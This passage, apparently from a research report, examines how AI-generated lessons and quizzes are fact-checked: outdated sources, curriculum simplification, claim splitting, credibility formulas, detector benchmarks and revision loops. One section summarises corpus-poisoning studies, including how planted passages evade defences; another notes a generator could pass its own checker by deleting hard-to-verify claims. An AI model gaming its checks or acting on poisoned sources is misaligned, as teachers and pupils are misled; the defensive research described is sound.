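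This suggests progress, but the two studies used different questions and scoring, and the products tested in 2024 did not take part in the second study. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were absent. Errors also still occur in practice. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool. It also advises reading the 2024 results with caution because of their age.

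When a school keeps an old edition in the same folder as a new one, an agent can retrieve outdated passages along with current ones. *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with more than 96,000 questions about facts that had changed between versions of Wikipedia. Adding an outdated passage to the current one cut accuracy by at least 20 percent in mainstream models. The models tended to say they did not know when they had no passage, but often gave a confident wrong answer when they had an outdated one.

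If the collection contains only the old book, as with the 2004 astronomy textbook, the checker gives no sign that anything is wrong. If both books are there, the checker can notice that they conflict, but only if it keeps reading after the first passage that settles the matter.

The remedy is to date every passage and let the search use the date. Ouyang and colleagues built a search engine that gives older documents less weight through a Gaussian decay, which has the general form

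weight = exp(−*a*² / 2σ²)

where *a* is the document's age and σ sets how fast the weight falls. With an invented σ of 10 years, a passage 5 years old keeps 88 percent of its weight and one 20 years old keeps 14 percent. This suits population figures but not Pythagoras' theorem, because a good explanation from 2004 would lose to a poor one from last year.

A better rule would discount only the kinds of facts that change. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, in *When Facts Change*, study whether a fact's changeability can help models choose between their memory and a supplied text when the two conflict, which they often do inconsistently. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) instead arranges the retrieved evidence into a graph of how events developed, and reports that plain RAG struggles when facts keep changing.

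A source can be current but apply to a different place, which its date will not reveal. For example, a passage stating that people can vote at 16 is correct for Austria but wrong in a lesson on American elections. To catch such mismatches, each passage needs a label for its country, curriculum and school year, and the checker has to compare the label with the lesson.

### When sources disagree, or the curriculum simplifies

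Sources can disagree without either being wrong. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of disagreement, including outdated information, disputed opinions, ambiguous questions and plain factual contradictions. These kinds need different responses. For example, a lesson should use the newer of two population figures, but it should probably present both sides of a historians' dispute.

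Of the four cases in this section, conflict between sources gives the checker the clearest signal, because one passage supports the claim and another contradicts it. But the software can lose that signal. For example, TeachMateGPT removes near-duplicates, so it could discard one of two paragraphs that differ only in "eight planets" and "nine planets". Going with the majority of sources is also unreliable, since two old textbooks would outweigh one new one. Some systems weight sources by credibility, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

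School curricula can also conflict with scientific sources because they simplify on purpose. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a language model restricted to material from the first years of American schooling. Asked what a magnet is, the model answered that it is a piece of metal made to attract or pull other metal pieces. A strict scientific checker would flag this answer because magnets do not noticeably attract copper or aluminium. The paper counts such answers as correct for the age group and compares them to a spiral curriculum, in which teachers introduce an idea early and refine it later.

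The checker could enforce either of two standards, which can give opposite marks to the same answer. Zheng and colleagues reward the system that repeats the textbook. *RARE* (2025), another test of RAG systems, requires a model that can answer correctly without retrieval to keep giving that answer even when the retrieved passage is wrong. With the altered textbook, the answer "infrared" fails Zheng and colleagues' test but passes *RARE*'s.

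There are good reasons to follow the curriculum when it conflicts with the model. Pupils sit exams based on it, and a worksheet that contradicts the textbook may confuse them or lose them marks. Simplifications are often deliberate choices by people who know the age group, and regions differ legitimately in what they teach. The model is also not always more reliable. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model with knowledge ending in 2022 that named China as the most populous country, although India overtook it in 2023. Teachers' preference for the prescribed textbook is another reason to follow the curriculum.

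The argument for following the science rather than the textbook is that the pupil will keep the belief after the exam. A checker that accepts a textbook's error also endorses it a second time, with a page reference. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests AI tutors under pressure from students, counts it as a failure when a tutor accepts a misconception because the student's notes or teacher supposedly support it. It also counts it as a failure when a tutor abandons the lesson's framing for a student's niche technical one, so it does not simply favour the most advanced account.

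The most workable rule is probably to use the curriculum to set how much a lesson explains and in what words, and science to judge whether a sentence is acceptable at all. The magnet sentence is acceptable because a later lesson can refine it to "some metals", but the ninth-planet sentence is not, because a later lesson would have to contradict it. The rule does not settle every case, since many courses teach that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, and later courses contradict that.

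A checker can at least give separate verdicts on whether a sentence fits the course and whether it is true by current science. If they differ, the teacher can decide. The second verdict needs sources from outside the course, such as a current reference work, because the checker cannot identify a textbook's simplifications from the textbook alone.

### Planted and altered documents

The last case is corpus poisoning, in which someone adds false documents to a source collection, or alters genuine ones, to make the system give a chosen wrong answer. The attacker needs only a way to put text into the collection. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats to RAG, notes that this requires no access to the language model.

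Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested defences with 100 questions from each of two public benchmarks, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Their main model was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, which received five passages per question. For each question, they compared the answers with and without planted passages, each with and without a defence. This let them count the bad answers that a defence caused as well as those it prevented.

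With one planted passage and no defence, 60 of the 100 HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's chosen answer. TrustRAG, a defence that filters passages and tries to resolve conflicts among them, removed it from 20 answers but introduced it into 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. However, this count included answers that mentioned the false claim only to reject it. A hand inspection confirmed 16 of the 20 removals and only 6 of the 20 introductions. When another language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, the number that did fell from 35 without the defence to 11 with it.

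In a test on Natural Questions with one planted passage, the model endorsed the false answer 42 times without a defence and 55 times when the prompt told it to be cautious about unreliable evidence. KeywordAgg, a defence adapted from an earlier system called RobustRAG, reduced the number to 20, and TrustRAG reduced it to 7. The warning may have increased the errors because the model could not tell which passage was unreliable, but Dahal and Xiong did not establish the reason.

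Another defence looked for unusual patterns in the search scores. It stopped 59 of 60 bad answers when there was one planted passage, but none when there were five. Planted passages presumably stand out only when there are genuine ones to compare them with. This matters for course collections, which may contain only one or two genuine passages on a minor topic.

None of these tests used an educational collection. The benchmarks consist of general-knowledge questions, and *GuardRAG* (2026), which proposes another filter for retrieved passages, also used public question-answering benchmarks. *KnowShiftQA* comes closest because it used altered textbooks, but the alterations simulated changes in the curriculum, and it tested no defences against an attacker. So we don't know how well these filters would protect a school.

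A checker that uses the same poisoned collection is unreliable, because the planted passage supports the false claim and faithfulness stays high. Conflict with a genuine passage may reveal the planted one, as in the previous case. But prevention is easier for a school than for a search engine. A course needs few documents, so the school can let a few named people add or change them and give everyone else read-only access. This rules out an open folder where students upload their notes. The school also needs to be careful with public websites. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025), which describes a course assistant, lists Wikipedia among typical "verified and curated sources", although anyone can edit most of its pages.

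A provenance record helps trace problems by listing each document's origin, date, approver and checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. If somebody later changes a word, the checksum no longer matches and the program can refuse to use the file. The record should also mark AI-written text. If a school saves its AI-written lessons in the same collection, a mistake in one lesson can be retrieved months later as evidence for the next, even without an attacker. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) lists poisoned memory and compounding hallucinations among the risks of retrieval agents that work in several steps.

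## Splitting a lesson into claims and judging each one

Most checkers split a lesson into claims so that they have something specific to look up, then find evidence for each claim and judge it separately. A page about Saturn may contain forty facts, a joke and two questions for the class, and no single textbook passage will support or contradict all of it.

In *A model for improving the accuracy of educational content*, Talaver and Vakaliuk describe a checker of this kind for teaching material. They designed it with company training in mind, where subject specialists increasingly write the courses themselves, but it accepts any text. They publish their main prompts and formulas, so we can trace how the program handles an error and see where it might miss one.

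### From paragraph to verdict

The program works in five steps:

1. It cuts the text into paragraphs and sentences, and a language model (GPT-4o mini) lists the factual claims in each sentence. Each claim must contain a single fact and enough context to search for on its own. The prompt excludes opinions, speculation and rhetorical questions.
2. The model goes over the claims again with the whole paragraph in view. It removes duplicates and fills in missing context, so that "it takes 12 years" becomes "Saturn takes 12 years to orbit the Sun".
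3. The program searches Google, Wikipedia and a store of documents for each claim.
4. The model labels each snippet it gets back as supporting, contradicting or neutral, and scores the credibility of the source from 0 to 1. The program drops snippets that are irrelevant or come from sources with low credibility.
5. The program combines the scores into a certainty that the claim is wrong. If this is above 0.6, it flags the claim and proposes a new version of the paragraph.

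This checker takes about a minute to check up to five paragraphs, and the model fees are roughly $0.50 for 3,000 pages. It can point to the phrase that seems wrong and show the teacher the snippets it based its verdict on, whereas TeachMateGPT's verification agent accepts or rejects a whole exam question.

The general method dates from about 2023. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination detectors and the tests used to score them, groups it under "decomposition and verification", along with FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024). FActScore breaks a text into "atomic facts" and counts the share that a reference source supports. It has no separate step for restoring context, according to *VeriFact* (2025), whereas SAFE does. Researchers built both to grade language models, so neither corrects the text.

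### The credibility formula

The prompt gives peer-reviewed work a credibility of 1.0, well-moderated crowd-sourced sites such as Wikipedia 0.8, reputable news outlets 0.6 and doubtful sources less. Let *C* be the sum of the scores of the contradicting snippets and *S* the sum for the supporting ones. Then

certainty that the claim is wrong = *C* / (*C* + *S*)

Neutral snippets do not count. Four invented cases show how the formula behaves:

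| Contradicting sources | Supporting sources | Calculation | Certainty | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 / 2.4 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.0 / 2.6 | 0.38 | No |
| None | None | Set to 0 | 0 | No |
| 0.5 | None | Average of the contradicting scores | 0.50 | No |

In the first case, the program flags, as intended, the lesson's claim that Saturn orbits the Sun in 12 years. A journal article and Wikipedia give 29 years, while a news site also gives 12.

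In the second case, only the journal article is right, and the false claim is not flagged because two pages with Wikipedia's rating repeat it. A claim is flagged only if *C* is more than one and a half times *S*. One journal article is therefore enough to flag a claim supported by one newspaper (1.0 / 1.6 = 0.63), but not a claim supported by one Wikipedia page (1.0 / 1.8 = 0.56). This threshold protects true claims from a single bad source, but it also makes popular misconceptions harder to flag.

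The formula also treats every snippet as independent evidence. The Google and Wikipedia searches could both return the same Wikipedia article, which would then count as two supporting sources of 0.8, as in the second case. Talaver and Vakaliuk mention no step for merging the copies. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that counts evidence with a common origin only once.

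The third case is the most worrying for AI-written text, because sources usually neither confirm nor deny invented facts. For example, astronomy sites do not deny that there is a planet called Marc. A page listing the eight planets may not help, since the prompt allows the label "contradicting" only if the evidence explicitly denies or disputes the claim. Talaver and Vakaliuk reason that a claim cannot be judged without evidence, and the rewriting step would have nothing to work from. A careful reviewer might still notice the claim about Marc, because the program highlights claims in red when its certainty is below 0.5.

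Other designs treat missing evidence as a separate result. *JointCQ* (2025) labels each claim as correct, hallucinated or unverifiable. *CourseBlueprint* (2026), a system that generates course videos, has an optional verifier that deletes both unsupported and contradicted claims. This would remove Marc, but also true statements that are missing from the sources, like the earlier one about Cassini.

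In the last case, the ratio would give 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, meaning complete certainty based on one doubtful website, so when all the evidence contradicts the claim, the program uses the average credibility instead. (It might also discard such a source in step 4, with the same outcome.) Because of this switch, adding evidence that supports a claim can cause the program to flag it. Two contradicting sources of 0.5 average 0.5, so the program doesn't flag the claim. If a third source of 0.5 supports the claim, the program goes back to the ratio, gets 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67 and flags it.

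Talaver and Vakaliuk acknowledge that the switch can look inconsistent. One remedy would be to use a single formula, *C* / (*C* + *S* + 0.5), for every case. It gives 0.62, 0.32, 0 and 0.50 for the four cases above, so all the verdicts stay the same. With this formula, more support always lowers the certainty that a claim is wrong.

The credibility scores are the model's own estimates, based on the website where it found the snippet. The scale has no entry for school textbooks, which are neither journals nor crowd-sourced sites, so the model has to estimate a score without guidance for the source that matters most in a course.

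In a demonstration, the program checked a passage on the 2007–2008 financial crisis that wrongly dated the start of the crisis to 2009, blamed a technology bubble for the stock market panic, put subprime mortgages at less than 1 percent of lending and called the crisis short-lived. The program changed all four statements. Talaver and Vakaliuk say they tested it on articles, some with altered facts, but they do not report how many articles they used, how many errors the program caught or how many true claims it flagged. The financial crisis is an easy subject for a web search because thousands of pages cover it.

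### Errors that never become claims

If the model misses a claim in step 1, no later step can catch it. Talaver and Vakaliuk admit that this sometimes happens but do not count how often. *VeriFastScore* (2025) gives a rough idea of the frequency for a different checker, which extracts and judges claims together to save time. The paper's first author reviewed the checker's output for 21 texts and found no invented claims, but about 29 percent of the texts had claims missing. In half of those cases, the checker had extracted claims only from the last few sentences. It was also less reliable on texts that mix facts with other material, as most lessons do.

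Later models may do better. *RefVerifier* (2026), which checks whether scientific manuscripts represent their references correctly, used GPT-5.6 Terra on eight manuscripts and found every claim it should have. Only 71 percent of its verdicts were right, so judging the claims was much harder than finding them. Claims are probably harder to find in a lesson, though, because it doesn't mark the relevant sentences with citations as a scientific paper does.

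Factual errors in questions are particularly easy to miss when extracting claims from teaching material. A worksheet may include the question, "Why does Saturn take only 12 years to orbit the Sun?" An extractor told to skip rhetorical questions could easily pass over it because it isn't a statement, yet a pupil will learn the wrong number from it. An extraction prompt for lessons should include an instruction to extract the assumptions in questions.

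Some statements depend on earlier ones. If the lesson continues, "So each season there lasts about three years", the textbook may not mention seasons, and the checker has to connect the sentence with the 12-year orbit. The same problem arises with uncited statements in the output of *deep research* agents, which write long reports from many sources. According to *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for such reports, its verifier could directly assess at most 62.5 percent of the checkable content. Tracing claims back to the earlier ones they relied on raised this to about 91 percent.

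Vague sentences get through because a search finds nothing that clearly contradicts them. Talaver and Vakaliuk give the example "the crisis significantly impacted the current economic situation", which doesn't identify the crisis or the period. Their prompt tells the model to give an ambiguous claim its "most concise and accurate interpretation". This could hide an error, because the model may approve a true reading of a sentence when a pupil would take the false one. Claimify, the extractor in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), instead identifies sentences that remain ambiguous in context. In a lesson, such a sentence should probably go back to the author even if one reading is true.

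To find errors of omission, like the missing F in the Teachers Pay Teachers alphabet, a checker would have to extract the main points from the textbook chapter and look for each one in the lesson. This would produce its own false alarms, because a good lesson deliberately leaves out most of the chapter.

### True statements that mislead together

A Japanese high school nearly showed its pupils an error that a claim-by-claim check would probably have missed. *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (Kumoi, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) describes lessons written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and read aloud by a synthetic voice. One lesson taught a decision-making method using the example of choosing a shop to buy a drink from. Claude set a limit of ten minutes' walk and wrote that all four shops met it. It then listed one shop as fifteen minutes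 away in a table and excluded that shop in the narration for being too far.

The shop is invented, so no outside source gives its distance, and each statement is reasonable by itself. The educator who reviewed the lesson noticed the contradiction and corrected it. Nobody audited the lesson independently, so we don't know whether other errors remained. A checker could look for contradictions like this by comparing the claims with each other as well as with the sources. A lesson with 50 claims has 1,225 pairs to compare, though a model can instead read the whole list at once.

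Statements can also mislead without contradicting each other. Suppose a history lesson reads, "In September 1939 Britain declared war on Germany. German troops poured into Poland." Both sentences are true, but a pupil could easily conclude that the declaration led to the invasion. In fact, Britain declared war because Germany had invaded Poland.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested checkers on this problem with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had a model retell each summary with the same events in a different order, so that the text implied false causes. They measured AUC, which is roughly the chance that a checker scores a faithful summary above a reordered one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. FActScore, which checks each claim separately, got 50.5 running on GPT-4o mini. The same model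 got 64.2 when it judged each summary as a whole, the best result of any checker in the initial comparison. Splitting the text into claims therefore removed what little ability the model had to notice the problem. Zheng, Lapata and Pan then built a checker that also compares the order of events, and it beat the other claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 percent.

Order is only one way to mislead with true statements. Mishra and colleagues cite an argument that a claim can be logically sound and still misleading, because readers infer more than the premises support. For example, a lesson that describes only a vaccine's side effects can mislead even if every claim in it is true, so checking each claim more accurately would not fix the problem.

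### How finely to split

Judging larger pieces of text has the opposite weakness, because a checker can miss one false part among several true ones. The sentence "Saturn is a gas giant, has rings and orbits the Sun every 12 years" is wrong only about the orbital period, so a checker that judges it whole may approve it. *CREDENCE* (2026) identifies this as the main failure on SciFact, a set of claims about scientific papers. However, only 12 percent of the claims it examined join two or more assertions, so splitting can do little for the others.

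Splitting also causes false alarms. A common rule, used in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), counts a claim as supported only if all its parts are. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of true parts, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject about 23 percent of true five-part claims (1 − 0.95⁵).

Both Mishra and colleagues and *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) point out that research has produced conflicting results on whether splitting helps overall. The second paper suggests this is because splitting helps only when each part has matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. If the search returns one general passage about Saturn for all three parts of the sentence above, splitting the sentence helps little.

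Hobbs and Hinson had mixed results with a checker that splits a claim and puts the parts to several language models. On summaries of news articles, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its models caught 21 when it read each summary whole. On claims from Wikipedia, the full checker accepted 71 percent of the supported ones, while the single model accepted 88 percent. AI agents reviewed the full checker's mistakes on the Wikipedia claims and attributed most of them to strictness, such as rejecting a fair paraphrase, but no person checked their review. A sentence full of dates and numbers is therefore probably worth splitting, but a textbook definition in the generator's own words may be safer to check whole.

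### Entailment models and trained detectors

Talaver and Vakaliuk prompt a general language model to judge each claim. How well this works depends partly on the prompt. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter one, with instructions to use no outside knowledge and to watch for numbers, units and qualifiers such as "approximately".

An entailment model does the same job but is smaller and needs less computing power. It receives a passage and a statement and estimates whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it or does neither. Given the passage "Saturn completes an orbit in about 29 years", it should label "Saturn takes 12 years to orbit the Sun" a contradiction. It should label "Saturn takes longer than Jupiter" as neither, because the passage does not mention Jupiter. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tests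 such detectors because they do not need expensive hardware. It also notes that when researchers first applied entailment models to summaries, in 2019, training on the standard data did not carry over well.

Training on examples of supported and unsupported claims addresses that problem. *MiniCheck* (2024) showed that a small model trained on artificial examples could match GPT-4 at checking a sentence against a document, and many later detectors follow it. *ThinknCheck* (2026), for instance, trains a small model to write a short rationale before giving a verdict.

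Trained detectors can look better than they are, though. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026), the small open model Mistral-7B scored 88.4 on SciFact after training on 1,008 examples, while GPT-5 scored 77.9 without any examples. These are macro-F1 scores, which average performance over the three possible verdicts. But every small language model trained on SciFact scored a perfect 100 on claims with insufficient evidence. Nothing else in the results suggests they were that capable, so they probably learned a quirk of the dataset. The paper's subtitle also mentions "structural dataset shortcuts". On refuted claims, which matter most in a lesson, GPT-5 scored 89.1 and Mistral-7B scored 78.6.

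Other detectors monitor the generator's internal state while it writes. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) adds a small classifier to the middle layers of an open model to estimate whether the passage supports each token (a word or part of a word). The best of the versions that can still write answers reached an AUC of 92.7 percent. The tests used Wikipedia facts that were too recent for the models to have learned, so anything missing from the passage had to be unsupported. In school subjects, however, models have already learned most of what is in the textbook. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a school that uses ChatGPT or Claude doesn't have.

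The 92.7 for RAGognizer and the 88.4 for Mistral-7B can't be compared directly, because one is for single tokens and the other for whole claims, and the errors in the two tests arose differently. Belikova and Rykov show that the same detector output can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks errors by character, word, entity or sentence.

### The best scores of 2026

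The most useful common test is LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 29,320 human-labeled claims. Each claim comes with a document, and the checker decides whether the document supports it. Checkers are scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so guessing scores 50%.

In November 2026 the best published system on the leaderboard, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45. Hobbs and Hinson measured 79.51 for GauntletScore, which their company sells. The difference is negligible, since GauntletScore's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 78.5 to 80.5. Progress on this test has been slow. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists two 2024 models, GPT-4o at 75.9 and GPT-4o mini, which Talaver and Vakaliuk's checker uses, at 74.0.

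Even with an average of 79.5, a checker would make enough wrong judgments to be hard to use in a classroom. The table applies the measured rates to the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, on the assumption that the sources support all the true claims and none of the false ones. "Reader A" is one of the three language models inside GauntletScore, used alone.

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | False claims flagged, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
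|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 39 | 172 |
| Reader A alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 33 | 104 |

A teacher using GauntletScore would get 211 flags, of which only 39 (18 percent) would be real errors. The hypothetical checker in the original example caught about as many errors with 20 false alarms. Balanced accuracy hides the false alarms because it weights true and false claims equally, although true claims greatly outnumber false ones in most lessons. A checker that flags only contradicted claims, as Talaver and Vakaliuk's does, should produce fewer false alarms but would miss more invented facts.

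When Reader A and a second model, Reader B, were both confident that the document supported a claim, GauntletScore accepted it without using its third model. This settled 20 percent of the claims and, more encouragingly, 98.7 percent of those verdicts were right. A school could use two cheap models in the same way to clear the easy statements, so that the teacher can concentrate on the rest.

These scores also don't measure search, because the test supplies the right document. In *RefVerifier*, GPT-5.6 Terra at its medium setting judged 73 percent of claims correctly when given the dataset's evidence. This fell to 64 percent in a condition labelled "Top 3", which presumably refers to the three best search results.

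None of the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact consists of course material. They cover news summaries, meetings, interviews, Wikipedia claims and various kinds of AI-written answers. ExpertQA is perhaps the closest to teaching, since specialists wrote its questions about their own fields, and it is also the hardest. GauntletScore got 60.0 on it and the leading published systems got between 59.0 and 60.6, which is not far above guessing. GauntletScore got 89.3 on LFQA, another set of long answers. Scores vary so much between these two datasets that the average of 79.5 is a poor guide to how a detector would do on a chemistry worksheet.

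Some work tests fact-checking on educational content. *ThinknCheck* introduces GSMClaims, a set of claims made from grade-school maths problems, but it tests arithmetic rather than whether a textbook supports a lesson. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), a language model judges whether a maths tutor's replies are factual, but it receives the correct solution with each reply, which a checker reading a new lesson does not have.

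*CourseBlueprint* could have provided the missing test, but its developers switched off the verifier in their reported experiments to save money. The verifier extracts the claims from a lesson's narration, compares them with the course sources and rewrites the text, much as Talaver and Vakaliuk's program does.

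## Rewriting a passage judged false

After a checker flags a passage, a program or a person has to decide whether to edit the sentence, regenerate the whole item, withhold it or pass it to a teacher.

A quiz might ask how long Saturn takes to orbit the Sun, offer 12, 29, 84 and 165 years, and mark 12 as correct, with an explanation defending that answer underneath. The smallest edit changes the answer key to 29 but leaves the explanation wrong. Regenerating the question could fix both, but the new question might contain other errors or test something else. Withholding the question keeps the error from pupils, but at the false-alarm rates of the best detectors of 2026, most withheld material would be correct. A teacher can make the best decision but has the least time. Talaver and Vakaliuk's program proposes a new version of the paragraph, while TeachMateGPT leaves flagged questions to the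 teacher.

*HLE-Verified* (2026), a project to repair faulty questions in the AI benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, combined these options. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to each question, correcting the problem first, then the solution, then the answer. If a repair would have substantially changed what the question tested, they marked the question as non-repairable. Other experts then chose between the proposals or combined them, making as few edits as possible, which produced 1,143 repaired questions. No school could afford this process for a worksheet, but a school could use the same rule to decide when a passage can't be repaired.

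### A generator and a detector in a loop

Wang and Katsaggelos (2026), in *Hallucination-Free Automatic Question & Answer Generation for Intuitive Learning*, propose revising a question until a detector finds no errors. Their system writes multiple-choice questions in the style of Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. A generator writes the question, four options, the answer and an explanation. The detector checks these for errors and sends feedback, which the generator uses to revise the question. The system runs on GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model.

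The detector looks for four types of error, and each *H* below is 1 if the error is present and 0 if not:

- *H*₁, inconsistency: the explanation does not lead to the given answer.
- *H*₂, impossible question: the number of valid answers is not exactly one.
- *H*₃, factual error: the explanation contains a claim that is not in a reference knowledge base.
- *H*₄, mathematical error: a line of reasoning ends in something other than the correct answer.

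The overall score is a weighted sum,

*H* = ω₁*H*₁ + ω₂*H*₂ + ω₃*H*₃ + ω₄*H*₄

where the weights ω add up to 1. The loop stops when *H* falls below a small threshold ε₁, or when it changes by less than another small threshold ε₂ from one round to the next.

The score changes in jumps, whereas the second stopping rule would suit one that falls smoothly. With equal weights, a question with one error scores 0.25. If the first rewrite fails to fix the error, the score is still 0.25, so the loop stops with the error in place. It also stops if the rewrite replaces a factual error with a mathematical one. Wang and Katsaggelos do not say whether the system then discards the question.

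Only *H*₃, the comparison with a knowledge base, can reveal the error in the Saturn question. The explanation supports the answer of 12 years, so *H*₁ is 0. Exactly one of the four options (29) is valid, so *H*₂ is 0 even though the answer key gives a different option. The question involves no calculation, so *H*₄ cannot detect the error either. The paper describes no working retrieval step that would make the comparison *H*₃ needs.

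The formula for *H*₃ also counts any claim missing from the knowledge base as false, so it would penalize true claims like the earlier statement about Cassini. The generator could improve its score by deleting such claims or by writing shorter explanations with fewer claims to check. Because *H*₃ covers only the explanation, it does not measure false assumptions in the question.

### What seven rounds can remove

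Wang and Katsaggelos report that hallucinations fell by about 50 percent after one round and by over 90 percent after seven. If every round halved the remaining hallucinations, seven rounds would leave 1 in 128, a fall of 99.2 percent. This is consistent with "over 90 percent" and with their description of the final rate as nearly zero. But if the true figure is close to 90 percent, the later rounds were much less effective than the first, because going from 50 percent of the original hallucinations to 10 percent in six rounds means removing on average only about 24 percent of the remainder each time.

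A slowdown would be unsurprising, because the rounds are not independent. The same model rereads nearly the same question, so an error that it missed once because it lacks the fact will probably escape it again. If a share *u* of the errors is invisible to the detector, and each round removes a share *r* of the visible ones, then the share left after *n* rounds is

*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero, but *u* never changes. The table compares steady halving with an invented case in which 8 percent of the errors are invisible and each round removes 54 percent of the others.

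| Rounds | Errors left, steady halving | Errors left, 8% invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 27% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| 20 | Almost none | 8.0% |

Both cases match the two reported figures, although one system eventually removes everything and the other gets stuck at 8 percent.

The share of errors that the checker never detects can be much larger than that. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026), a research review, describes a test in which GPT-4 looked for 44 flaws that experts had identified in dental questions. GPT-4 found all seven duplicate questions but only one of the six incorrect or missing answers. If it missed the other five in every round, repeated checking and rewriting would not remove them. A newer model would probably find more.

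How the errors were counted matters even more. Wang and Katsaggelos tested "a sample" of questions without stating its size, and they describe no human labelling. If the detectors also produced the reported error rates, those rates leave out any errors the detectors can't detect. The measured rate would then approach zero almost automatically, because the loop keeps rewriting until the detector finds no errors or progress stops. So the results may show only that GPT-4.1-nano can write questions that pass its own checks.

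Other work gives mixed results on whether repeated revision helps. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five passes of a model revising its own answer and found almost no gain after the first. It recommends independent attempts or external verification instead. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20 percent after one round, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third, reaching 68 and 61 percent respectively. The paper attributes this to weaker models making more calculation errors, which are easy to fix on review, while stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. If so, the revision loop will help less as generators improve.

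Even a perfect detector would not guarantee a repair. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing tasks with requirements that a program could check exactly, such as a word count. The program reported every remaining fault, and each model had up to eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4 percent for the small model Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In failed attempts, models often repeated an earlier draft word for word. Meeting a length requirement is different from correcting a fact, but these results suggest that the best models can act on clear feedback, so their main difficulty is probably getting correct feedback.

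### The invented artist

Kwartler, Berman and Aqrawi (2024) ran one of the earlier experiments with a reviewing agent in *Good Parenting is all you need*. They asked language models to write a blog post about "the Danish artist Flipfloppidy", who does not exist. A second model reviewed the post for false statements, and the first could then revise it. They paired each of seven models as writer with every model as reviewer, including itself, and ran each pairing 100 times, for 4,900 runs in total.

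Llama 3 70B, one of the stronger models, identified the hallucination in 98 percent of cases and corrected its own text in 86 percent. Mixtral 8x7B identified it in 55 percent and corrected its text in 46 percent, and Gemma 7B identified no hallucinations in several pairings. These models are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

After a review, GPT-4 Turbo kept writing about Flipfloppidy but presented the artist as fictional, which the paper calls a successful revision. Gemma did much the same, but the paper treats that as a failure. GPT-4o removed the falsehood by changing the subject, replacing Flipfloppidy with Asger Jorn, a real Danish painter.

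The experiment is also an easy test because it uses one fictional artist, Flipfloppidy, and any post that presents the artist as real is wrong from its first line. In a lesson, the error is more often one wrong number among many correct statements. The experiment included no accurate posts about real artists, so it could not measure false alarms, and a reviewer that flagged everything would get a perfect detection score.

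*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) shows that realistic errors can be much harder to find. It tested GPT-5.4, a far newer model, on 147 errors taken from published corrections. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 10.6 percent for identifying the sentences that contained errors. Finding some of these errors required background knowledge that the text did not supply, which is a good reason to give a checker sources.

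Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation Using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks*, later extended the idea to 310 prompts about invented subjects such as kingdoms and libraries. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote each text, and two GPT-4o reviewers rewrote it in turn. The paper's hallucination score improved on 302 of the 310 prompts. However, the score improves when a text contains disclaimers such as "fictional", and the reviewers had instructions to add them, so it partly measures whether the reviewers followed instructions. The first version of the paper reported changes of 826 and 2,737 percent. The revised version of November 2026 withdrew these percentages because the starting score was close to zero, and corrected a sign error in the formula.

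In one example, the first model described a lost Library of Avencord. The first reviewer's version began, "Legend tells of the grand Library of Avencord". This sounds more careful but is still false, because there is no such legend. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when feedback is weak, revision may only rephrase an error, and a wrong assumption can survive several rounds.

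### Errors that a correction adds

A model asked to fix one number in a paragraph often rewrites the whole paragraph. It may drop the word "about", replace a technical term with a near-synonym, or alter a true sentence next to the false one. If the checker flags a correct passage, the model is still told to change it.

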